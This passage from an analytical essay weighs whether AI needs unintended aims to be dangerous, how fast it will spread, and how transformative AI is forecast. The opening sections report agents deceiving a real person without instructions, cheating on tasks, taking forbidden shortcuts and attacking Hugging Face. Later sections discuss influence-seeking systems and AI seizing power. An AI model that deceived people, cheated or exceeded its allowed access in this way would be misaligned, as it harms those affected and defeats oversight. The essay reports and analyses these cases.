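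These conditions don't explain everything, because in some runs the agent had all the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly and still went outside them. AISI never told any agent to deceive anyone, and Scientific American reports that the institute called this its clearest example of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions. The results show that current agents can depart from their instructions in this way, which some sceptics had doubted, but not how often they do.

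They also leave the cause open. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether such behaviour can be traced to particular training runs that rewarded it. If a few badly designed tasks taught the models to cheat, developers might be able to fix the problem, but better tasks will help much less if almost any agent that is good at hard tasks learns to look for such shortcuts.

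Karnofsky could fairly point out that neither incident involved a tool in his sense. If a person had needed to approve each action, someone would probably have stopped the attack on Hugging Face early. But checking just the agents' messages and files, at a minute each, would have taken one person nearly 1,200 hours, or about 29 working weeks. The incidents are therefore evidence that agents are dangerous and that doing without them would take a lot of human time.

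### Harm without a misaligned system

Another reply to the sceptic accepts that every AI might do what its user asks. Gwern notes that route-finding apps change the traffic they predict, and that people in Los Angeles and elsewhere have accused the apps of making it worse. A standard example from the mathematics of road networks shows how this can happen.

Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from a suburb to a city each morning by either a northern or a southern route. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. The narrow road comes first on the northern route and last on the southern route. Half the drivers take each route, so everyone's journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

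An app then finds a shortcut that connects the two routes in the middle and takes almost no time, so a driver can now use both narrow roads. A narrow road takes only 40 minutes even if every car uses it, while a wide road takes 45, so the app correctly tells each driver to take both narrow roads. Everyone's journey now takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver can save time by ignoring the advice, since switching to either wide road would make the journey 85 minutes. Each of the 4,000 copies of the app has served its user well, but every user's journey is now longer than it was before the app found the shortcut.

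Some writers expect similar failures on the scale of a civilisation. In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that AI will make people much better at achieving what they can measure. Reported crimes, profits and how persuaded someone feels are easier to measure than safety, real value or truth. He expects that as AI gets better at improving the measurements, they will become less reliable guides to what people wanted, and people will gradually lose the ability to correct society's course.

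The tools in this future can still do harm. A system told to reduce reported crime could do so by discouraging victims from calling the police, which meets the stated goal but not the intended one. The second half of Christiano's essay also describes systems that learn to seek influence for themselves, which is misalignment in the fullest sense.

Critch's version, in a 2021 essay on what he calls multipolar failure, depends more on the interactions between systems. In his scenario, companies automate their management one function at a time because those that do grow faster. Eventually most of them trade mainly with one another, in ways too fast and complicated for people to follow. Together they use up resources that people need but machines don't. If one company slows down, another takes its place. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that continues whichever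 agents take part.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues, including Krueger, explain in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) why institutions might stop serving people even without a sudden takeover. Governments, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people. A state needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. If AI can do the work, this need weakens, and so does the pressure to treat people well. Kulveit and colleagues also expect the losses to reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer depend on workers could use their wealth to influence laws, which could further reduce voters' power.

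One objection is that people would still own the companies and elect the governments. Retired people, for example, do little paid work, but in many countries they have pensions and considerable political power. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that retired people live among workers who expect to retire one day, and that someone has to enforce the laws that protect property. If AI enforced those laws, its loyalty would matter a great deal.

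Christiano objected in the comments on Critch's essay that much of the scenario looked like a failure to align the individual systems. An AI that really served a company's shareholders would presumably warn them that its plans were going to kill them. The objection is strongest when the outcome is extinction, which harms the shareholders too. It is weaker when the owners benefit and other people lose, or when each owner's best choice depends on what everyone else does. An honest adviser might tell a company that the race is bad for everyone but that dropping out alone would bankrupt it, and as the traffic example shows, both could be true. AI might help companies negotiate an agreement, but they would still have to want one and be able to enforce it.

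Another weakness of the gradual scenarios is that they describe pressures that would reduce human influence but give little indication of how strong these would be compared with opposing pressures, such as elections, strikes, regulation and people's preference for dealing with other people. The scenarios make a loss of influence plausible, but they don't show that it would become permanent.

### The risks that survive if AI remains a tool

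Even if the sceptic is right that AI will remain a tool, catastrophe could still happen in several ways. The table separates these from the ways that require an AI to have unintended aims. "Approval" means that a person must agree to each action before the AI's advice has any effect.

| Risk | Unintended aims needed? | Would approval prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, such as designing a weapon | no | no, because the person wants the result |
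| Concentrated power | no | no, if the people in charge approve |
| Accidents from wrong or misunderstood advice | no | only if somebody notices the error |
| Gradual loss of influence | no | it might slow the process |
| Forbidden shortcuts, as in July 2026 | yes, at least as steps towards a goal | usually, if the person understands the action |
| Deliberate seizure of power by AI | yes | yes, unless the AI manipulates the person |

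Misuse may become easier as tools improve. Drexler acknowledges that advanced services could empower people with bad intentions, although the same services could help detect them. Bengio and colleagues warn that someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next to achieve a goal, doing it, and reporting the result. A short program could automate this. A design that is safe in its developers' hands therefore still needs security and laws to keep it safe.

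Better control over AI can worsen the risk of concentrated power. A ruler who depends on soldiers and officials has to worry that they will refuse an order, and AI that always obeyed would remove this check.

Tools can cause harm even when the people directing them have no malice. Gwern points out that the more people trust a tool, the less carefully they check its answers, and that a summary of a plan may leave out the one disadvantage they would have cared about. Drexler gives the example of products that please the people they harm, such as games designed to be addictive.

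An argument based on these risks has to replace the premise about aims with a claim about people or institutions, such as that someone will use AI to do great harm or that competition will push everyone towards a result nobody wants. The premise about control also changes. People might be able to switch off every tool and still be unable to stop a ruler who controls the tools, or a race that no company can safely leave.

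The remedies differ too. Karnofsky thought in 2012 that if people were likely to launch dangerous agents in a race for power, the right response was security to stop them, since anyone that reckless would probably ignore research on making agents safe. Such security would help against misuse, but it could concentrate power further if it restricted the best tools to a few companies or governments.

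## Do impact-based definitions assume that AI will spread quickly?

People who agree that AI will transform the world still disagree about how long it will take. Some expect AI to take decades to spread through firms, hospitals and governments, however capable it becomes. To them, the phrase "transformative AI by 2035" looks misleading, because it seems to assume that AI will spread fast enough to cause a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution by then.

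The trick would beg the question, which means relying on a premise that already contains the point in dispute. Suppose a town is arguing about whether commuters would use a new tram. An official defines a "modern tram" as one that carries half of all commuters. Engineers say the town could have a modern tram by 2030, and the official concludes that half of all commuters will travel by tram that year. The engineers meant only that the rails and carriages would be ready, so nobody has given a reason to expect that commuters will use them.

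### From the laboratory to the economy

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for slow spread, or diffusion, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI will change the world as gradually as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they count electricity as a normal technology too. They divide the process into four stages. The table extends an example from Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship.

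| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of a method | a new language model | computing costs, too little real-world data, researchers all pursuing the same popular ideas |
| Innovation, which turns the method into a product | a legal research tool built on the model | errors that appear only in real use, know-how that nobody has written down |
| Adoption by a person or firm | one law firm starts using the tool | habits, the time it takes to learn, fear of mistakes |
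| Diffusion through society | most law firms use it and reorganise their work around it | regulation, restructuring, changes that many organisations must make together |

Better models directly speed up only the first stage. According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, within three hours AlphaZero became better at chess than any human because it could play against itself and its mistakes did no harm. Self-driving cars have also improved through trial and error, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this took over two decades because a car's mistakes can kill people.

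Hospitals have similar reasons for caution. A tool for predicting sepsis, made by the software company Epic, seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been "predicting" infections that doctors were already treating. Narayanan and Kapoor had also listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child abuse, and most relied on decades-old statistical methods.

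Adoption can look faster than it is, because people can have access to AI, or use it occasionally, without changing how they work. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. Narayanan and Kapoor report in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its hundreds of millions of users tried one on any given day.

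### What happened with electric motors

Much of the historical evidence for slow diffusion comes from a short paper on electricity by the economic historian Paul David (1990), who hoped it would explain why computers had done so little for productivity. David remarked that an observer in 1900 might have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to History News Network. Yet in 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, according to David's figure in Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

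A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which drove every machine through belts that all ran at the same speed. Builders therefore stacked the floors around the engine. Owners who replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the belts and the building gained very little. The large gains came only when owners redesigned their factories around production lines, which also meant giving workers more freedom and changing how they hired and trained them. This took nearly 40 years from the opening of Edison's first central generating station.

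Electricity is only one case, and it differs from AI in that factory owners had to buy motors and put up buildings, whereas a firm can try a new AI model on the day it comes out. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, but think that easier access has probably made diffusion only slightly faster. Whether they are right depends on how much of the 40-year delay came from waiting for equipment and how much came from working out what to do with it. The two are hard to separate because owners learned how to use electricity partly by building new factories.

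### How Acemoglu gets such a small number

Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics in 2024, has estimated how much AI will raise total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses a version of a result called Hulten's theorem:

productivity gain ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

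*AI Economics* (2026), a blog post, summarises his inputs. The tasks that GPT-4 could do in principle make up 18% to 19% of the wage bill, but Acemoglu assumes that firms will use AI for only about a quarter of them, or roughly 4.6% of the total. An average cost saving of about 14% on those tasks would then give his result:

0.046 × 0.143 ≈ 0.0066

This is a gain of 0.66% over ten years, which Acemoglu presents as an upper limit. He thinks the true figure is lower, because the early experiments tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn and have clear measures of success, and later gains will have to come from harder tasks. His first draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), had a limit of 0.71%. Lichtenberg (June 2026) gave Acemoglu's estimate as roughly 0.55% in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*.

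Others have used the same method with different inputs. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) considers a wider range of occupations. Anthropic's estimate of January 2026, which *AI Economics* compares with Acemoglu's, uses records of what people actually do with its Claude models:

| | Acemoglu | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the wage bill | 18–19%, of which firms use AI for about a quarter | 18–20%, all of it in use |
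| Time for a task that took an hour | about 45 minutes | about 6 minutes |
| Effect on annual productivity growth | 0.06 points | 1.8 points, or 0.7–1.2 after adjustments |
| Total after ten years | at most 0.66% | about 20%, or 7–13% after adjustments |

The two estimates start from almost the same share of work, so nearly all of the difference comes from how much of that work people do with AI and how much time they save. Anthropic's figures are more recent, but they come from a company that sells AI, and people tend to use Claude for tasks they expect it to do well. Acemoglu's figures come from randomised experiments, which avoid the second problem, but the experiments took place in 2022 and 2023 with much weaker AI.

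Neither number is much evidence about transformative AI. Acemoglu's estimate is for AI that makes a small share of existing tasks slightly cheaper, and he says the method applies only as long as AI's effects come from cost savings on individual tasks. The method leaves out any new technology that AI might invent. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* points out that many other academic economists expect immense effects on growth. Acemoglu's result is good evidence that the AI of 2023 was not about to transform the economy, but a forecast of TAI by 2035 is about AI that could do far more.

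### What "by 2035" assumes on each reading

In another 2025 essay, AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor object directly to impact-based definitions, such as the one in OpenAI's charter. They argue that whether AI outperforms people at most valuable work is a fact about the world, not a property of any machine. For example, no AI system can do everything a medical researcher does if society won't let it run large experiments on people. They conclude that such definitions are useless in practice because no one can use them to anticipate how diffusion will turn out.

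This is a reasonable complaint about the actual-effect reading, on which AI is transformative only once a transition is at least under way. Forecasting TAI by 2035 in this sense means forecasting fast diffusion. Suppose, with invented figures, that two people both see a 60% chance that developers will have capable enough AI by 2030. One sees a 10% chance that it would then set off a transition within five years, and the other sees a 70% chance. Their probabilities of getting TAI by 2035 in this way are 6% and 42%, even though they agree about the technology.

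Neither of them has assumed what they need to prove. A forecast can have implications that other people reject, as long as the forecaster argues for those implications. The official would be wrong to support the date with evidence about capability alone, such as test scores, and then announce that rapid change is coming because TAI is coming.

The assumption about speed also comes from a forecast's date rather than the definition. Narayanan and Kapoor note that annual growth during the industrial revolution averaged less than 3%, and was remarkable because it lasted for so many decades. If AI took 60 years to have an effect of the same size, it would still be transformative. "Transformative AI by 2100" assumes much less about diffusion than "transformative AI by 2035" does. A critic who expects AI to be as important as electricity, but to spread more slowly than its promoters claim, could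 accept the 2100 forecast.

On the conditional-effect reading, as in Cotra's growth definition, a forecast concerns only what would happen if people used the AI wherever that would be profitable. It doesn't assume that people will adopt AI quickly. But the condition is less clear than it seems, as the factory example shows.

Whether a technology would transform industry if people used it wherever it was profitable depends on which firms we imagine using it. Electric motors would have made little difference in the factories of 1900, because a motor attached to the old belts was often not worth buying. They would have made an enormous difference in factories designed for production lines, but most of those didn't exist yet and people were still working out how to run them. Someone judging the AI of 2035 has to make the same choice. They can imagine adding AI to the firms of 2035, in which case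 the effect might be modest. Or they can imagine firms that have already spent 30 years reorganising around AI, but this assumes diffusion has finished before the test begins and attributes the effects of decades of other people's inventions to the software.

Critics can therefore accept a conditional claim such as "This AI would transform the economy if firms everywhere had adapted to it" and still reject the conclusions people draw from it. The claim could be true even if the AI still hadn't transformed the economy after 50 years.

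The capability reading seems least open to the charge that it assumes AI will spread quickly. Anyone who wants to conclude from it that the world will change by some date must add a separate, explicit premise about how AI will be used, which critics can reject.

Narayanan and Kapoor have an objection to this reading too, though, which is that slow diffusion could delay the capability itself.

In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation, Cotra sums up two reasons AI progress may be slow. Developers have to wait for data on how their systems fail in the real world, and people may be reluctant to be guinea pigs while the systems still make mistakes. If so, the premises about arrival and use aren't independent, because a system that can do most jobs may not exist until weaker systems are widely used in those jobs.

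In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, disputes that AI must go through a long period of real-world testing. Some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours at the wheel, while self-driving cars took decades. This is probably because AI learns less from each example than people do, and the group sees no reason why that should always be true. The comparison shows that a long period of testing isn't inevitable. But a teenager also brings years of experience of roads, objects and other people, and showing that AI will catch up by any particular date takes a separate argument.

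### Impact that is "locked in"

Forecasters can avoid any assumption about speed by predicting when the impact will be "locked in", as Muehlhauser does. He says in a footnote that Open Philanthropy didn't necessarily expect the impact itself by 2036, its forecast date, only a decent chance that it would be more or less locked in by then. A delay of 40 years would therefore not count against the forecast.

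However, it is hard to tell when an impact becomes locked in. David writes that farsighted engineers around 1900 already foresaw how electricity would change factories, shops and homes. In hindsight, the change could be called locked in by 1900, when almost nobody had electric light. But engineers also foresee changes that never happen, and no measurement made in 1900 could have shown whether this one would happen.

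Narayanan and Kapoor would deny that an invention locks in much. They write that if steam power had been enough to cause an industrial revolution, the Roman Empire would have had one. They think progress also depends on other inventions, culture and politics. The locked-in version of the forecast therefore replaces the assumption that AI will spread quickly with the assumption that it will spread eventually, whatever people do. This is easier to believe, but critics who emphasise human choice can still reject it.

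People may also still be able to improve the outcome of a change that is locked in. Even if nobody could have prevented electrification after 1900, people had decades to write safety codes and decide who would own the power stations. Kokotajlo's "point of no return" requires much more than lock-in, because people must lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Anyone who argues that locked-in impact will lead to catastrophe still has to show that people couldn't use the delay before the impact to improve the outcome.

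### AI that matters before it spreads

The AI Futures Project argues more directly that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but individual doctors don't wait for their hospitals. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It also cites Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" one day in 2025. The company took it down briefly, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions.

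Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such surveys mix serious uses with trivial ones. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% the year before. They add that even unreliable AI is useful for catching errors, so a doctor who asks for a second opinion hasn't handed over the decision.

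Narayanan and Kapoor seem to have the stronger argument about ordinary jobs, because whether someone has ever used AI is a poor measure of how much depends on it. But the AI Futures Project's main argument doesn't rely on ordinary jobs. In its scenario, the users who matter most are AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies face few regulations, know how to use their own models and can start using a new one immediately. If AI speeds up their research enough, the result could be extremely capable systems in a world where most firms have barely changed.

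This is a good reply to the charge of begging the question, because a risk argument based on it requires only a few users. It also challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's view that risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, most of the activity came from a model not yet available to customers.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that OpenAI had still given the agents computers, tools and a way to reach the outside world. They distinguish capability, which belongs to the system, from power, which depends on what people allow it to do. Better isolation would probably have prevented the attack. But that argument is about control, and it doesn't depend on how quickly AI spreads. Slow diffusion gives people time to learn from mistakes in hospitals and law firms, but it doesn't slow a company's use of its own models.

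The two sides also disagree about what would happen after research sped up. Narayanan and Kapoor think that the main limits on AI's power lie outside the technology, and that AI therefore couldn't remove them by improving its own design. The AI Futures Project thinks that superintelligent AI could get around many of these limits, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. In a footnote in their newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

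The evidence is mixed. Second Thoughts reported that the AI Futures Project itself estimated that events had moved about 65% as fast as *AI 2027* predicted, but that AI had sped up AI research by only 17% of the predicted amount. The second figure matters more for the group's argument, because the rest of the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research.

### What the two sides agree on

Later in 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and three contributors to *AI 2027* published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning systems that can learn, adapt, work on their own and cooperate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply. Until then, they expect that people whose tasks AI takes over will probably be able to switch to others,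 and that industries will hand over work gradually.

They also agree that the world would not be normal at all if strong AGI were developed *and deployed* within a decade. This is a large concession, because many of the obstacles to diffusion come from current AI's inability to pick up unwritten know-how or cope with unfamiliar procedures. Strong AGI could do both by definition, so a firm could take it on much as it takes on a new employee. Some obstacles would remain, such as clinical trials that take years and laws that require a human doctor, but there would be fewer of them.

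Narayanan and Kapoor avoid the conclusion by doubting the premise about arrival. They think that whether a system counts as strong AGI depends on its surroundings as well as the system itself, and that developers could build it only through long experience in the real world. They expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The *AI 2027* team's median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035. The dispute about how fast AI will spread is therefore largely a dispute about whether AI that spreads easily can be built in a laboratory.

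The definition of strong AGI could also beg the question. It includes the ability to adapt to a new workplace, which the available tests may not measure. Someone might show that AI is likely to match top humans on all of these tests, call this strong AGI, and infer that firms will adopt it easily, when they may only have assumed that it can adapt. Both sides expect AI to saturate most existing benchmarks within a few years, but say they wouldn't be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029.

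### Adoption and output in 2026

Newer data measure several of the stages separately. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI, and *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share that do rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. The wording of the question didn't change, so it can't explain the rise. If the share kept growing by half a percentage point a month, it would reach 80% in almost ten years, or in about seven if it followed the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies. But a firm counts as a user however little it uses AI, so the economy could be far from transformed even at 80%.

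*The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) reports that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents in 2026, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms that reported any effect on earnings stayed at 37%. People who expect AI to spread quickly can cite the growth in agent use, while sceptics can cite the unchanged share reporting an effect on earnings. The history of electrification suggests that both could be right, since factory owners also spent years investing in equipment before they learned how to profit from it. However, these figures come from firms' own reports, and it is hard for a firm to know what it would have earned without AI.

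Programming is where AI has spread fastest, so it offers a better test of whether use leads to output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan (2026) reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Downloads did not rise correspondingly. Amdahl's law could explain the gap. If writing code were 36% of the work of a release and became 2.8 times as fast, releases would rise by:

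1 / (0.64 + 0.36/2.8) − 1 ≈ 0.30

This is only an illustration, because producing more code isn't the same as producing it faster. But it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's observation that AI often speeds up parts of the work that weren't the bottleneck. The missing downloads are also a problem for optimists, since software that nobody installs adds nothing to the economy.

Revenue is the best evidence on the other side. OpenAI's annualised revenue grew from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025 (Sherwood News, 2026, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*). Anthropic's was above $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to a Reuters source (Reuters, 2026, *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*). A commenter at Second Thoughts argued that the revenue trend should count for much more than anecdotes about firms that struggle to integrate AI. Customers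 who pay more every month presumably expect to gain something, but they may be paying for experiments or for code that never becomes a product. And $65 billion is still less than 0.1% of world output.

These figures can't settle the disagreement, because both sides expected the next few years to look like this. Even the *AI 2027* authors thought that the world would probably look basically the same in early 2029. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of inferring from gradual effects that AI must be like earlier technologies, when the effects might be gradual only at first. If the AI Futures Project is right, the change will begin with research inside a few companies, and a survey of all US firms would barely show it.

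## Can forecasts and rules be built on a definition by effects?

AI's largest effects may take decades to appear, or they may begin inside a few companies where outsiders can barely see them. Either way, a company has to decide whether to release a model, and a government whether to regulate it, before anyone can observe how the model affects the world. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* relates this to the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people don't understand its effects well enough to choose good legal categories, but the wrong categories can do harm once they are in law.

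### What would have happened without AI?

When the effects do appear, someone has to show that AI caused them. A drug trial compares patients who took the drug with similar patients who didn't, but there is no similar world economy without AI to compare with ours. If annual growth rose to 6% after AI spread, economists would have to estimate what it would have been otherwise. They would attribute three percentage points to AI if their estimate was 3%, and four if it was 2%.

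This is difficult even for a single company. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times and says the faster progress began in October 2025. METR published its report in November 2026, so the public learned of the change about a year after it began.

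*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR also had to guess how much of the acceleration was due to AI, and suggested perhaps 80%. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in proportional terms, it makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8). With METR's low and high figures for the total acceleration, the same share gives 1.2 and 2.4 times. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

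### Every task or every occupation?

Forecasters can avoid the problem of attribution by predicting what AI will be able to do, but their answers then depend heavily on how someone describes the ability. The clearest evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the third survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 2,778 researchers about the future of AI, including two very similar milestones:

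- High-level machine intelligence: unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers.
- Full automation of labour: unaided machines can do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers.

Both questions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so respondents should use the capability reading. The table gives the years by which the researchers as a group saw a 50% chance of each milestone. The first row comes partly from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and the last from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the newest survey.

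| Year of survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The gap is strange because occupations are made up of tasks. If machines can do every task by 2042, it is hard to see which occupations could take another 56 years to automate. In *AI Impacts Survey*, thezvi asks whether the researchers really expect people to have AI that does everything better and then leave it unused for generations.

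Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, researchers also considered four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem harder. They may not have thought of physical work until they read the word "occupation". They may also have predicted when employers would actually replace people, despite being instructed not to.

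Researchers most often named an occupation in computing or mathematics as one of the last that machines would take over. This doesn't fit the explanation about physical work very well, though the researchers may have overrated the difficulty of their own field. If the last explanation is right, the actual-effect reading affected the answers even though the question explicitly excluded it.

A second framing effect comes from the format of the question, whatever the milestone. Grace and colleagues gave half the researchers fixed years and asked for probabilities, and gave the other half fixed probabilities and asked for years. The first group's answers gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task within 34 years, while the second group's gave the same chance within 17 years. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues weighted them equally.

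AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* also proposes combining the answers about tasks and occupations and reporting a range instead of one year, which makes the uncertainty much easier to see. The combined answers give a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. But combining them makes sense only if both groups of respondents were predicting the same event. If one group was predicting capability and the other adoption, the result is not a forecast of either.

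### Forecasts available in 2026

Other forecasters have used other milestones. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel in April and May 2026 about a commercially available AI system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

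Metaculus uses sets of tests. Its "first general AI system" must pass a long Turing test, assemble a model car, answer exam questions in many subjects and solve programming problems. Its "weakly general" AI must pass an easier set. The AI Futures Project forecasts decisions that AI companies would make. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) uses the milestone of an "automated coder", AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues use a more demanding milestone, AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

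| Forecasters | Milestone | Condition | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | every task | no major disruption to science | 2042 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | every occupation | none stated | 2098 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | nearly all non-physical work | it happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | nearly all non-physical work | it happens before 2100 | 2047 |
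| Metaculus, July 2026 | weakly general AI | none | 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | first general AI system | none | 2032 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | automated coder | not clearly stated | mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | no substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 |

The dates differ partly because different people gave them. AI Impacts' newest survey also appeared in September 2026, but its answers are from December 2024. According to Portfolio, it probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies. The gap between tasks and occupations is better evidence about the effect of wording, because both answers come from the same survey and the same kind of people.

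The expert panel gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 only on the condition that it arrives before 2100, which the median expert thinks is 80% likely. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Under the same condition, the panel gives a 75% chance by 2065, so if the probability rises steadily between those dates, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine medians. The panel was also predicting whether most of its own members would agree that AGI exists, and the dispute over GPT-6 Astra suggests that agreement could come later than AGI itself.

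The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about effects directly, using a scale on which electricity is a "technology of the century" and agriculture a "technology of the millennium". On average, experts gave a 24% chance that AI would be comparable to agriculture by 2040, and an 11% chance that it would be comparable to the rise of humans. Together, these give a 35% chance of something like transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense. The same experts' answers about AGI imply only about a 20% chance by 2039. The gap makes sense if, as Karnofsky thought, AI can transform the world without outperforming most professionals at everything. But the scale doesn't specify how to measure a technology's importance, so some experts may have had a smaller change in mind.

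Forecasters who choose a precise milestone still have to connect it to something they can measure. In early 2026, Kokotajlo moved his estimate for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that he now thought the same milestone would require 80% reliability on tasks that take people one year, rather than three. If the length of task that AI can do doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months (4 × log₂ 3).

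Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, later preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. In their simple model, the speed-up minus 1 grows exponentially until it reaches the level of an automated coder:

months remaining = D × log₂((T − 1) / (S − 1))

S is the speed-up today, T is the speed-up that corresponds to an automated coder, and D is the number of months in which S − 1 doubles. Kokotajlo's estimates are 2 for S, 20 for T and 5 for D. The AI Futures Project mentions other evidence about S, from a study that found as little as 1.04 (though probably too low, because keen users of AI were less likely to take part) to a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported 4. Starting from August 2026 and leaving T and D unchanged, the model gives:

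| Speed-up today | Months remaining | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 44 | spring 2030 |
| 2 | 21 | spring 2028 |
| 4 | 13 | autumn 2027 |

People who disagree about how much of today's programming speed is due to AI therefore differ by about two and a half years over the date. The problem of attribution remains even though the forecast is of a capability instead of an effect, because the forecast relies on an effect that people are trying to measure now.

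### How a demanding definition leads to 0.4%

The definition can also lead to much lower forecasts. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) wrote *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* for a contest run by Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy defined AGI as something like AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean that the systems must be in use at scale by 2043. They set the cost at $25 an hour, including any robot bodies.

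Many impressive systems wouldn't meet the definition. An AI with human-level intelligence that advised governments and wrote well-cited scientific papers wouldn't count if it needed too much computing power. Robots that could do most human labour wouldn't count either if they cost more than low-paid workers.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply ten probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps:

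- Developers invent the necessary algorithms: 60%.
- They find a way for AI to learn faster than people: 40%.
- Running the AI costs less than $25 an hour: 16%.
- Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers: 60%.
- Chip and power production grows enough: 46%.
- Regulation doesn't derail progress: 70%.
- Delays caused by AI itself don't: 90%.
- Wars don't: 70%.
- Pandemics don't: 90%.
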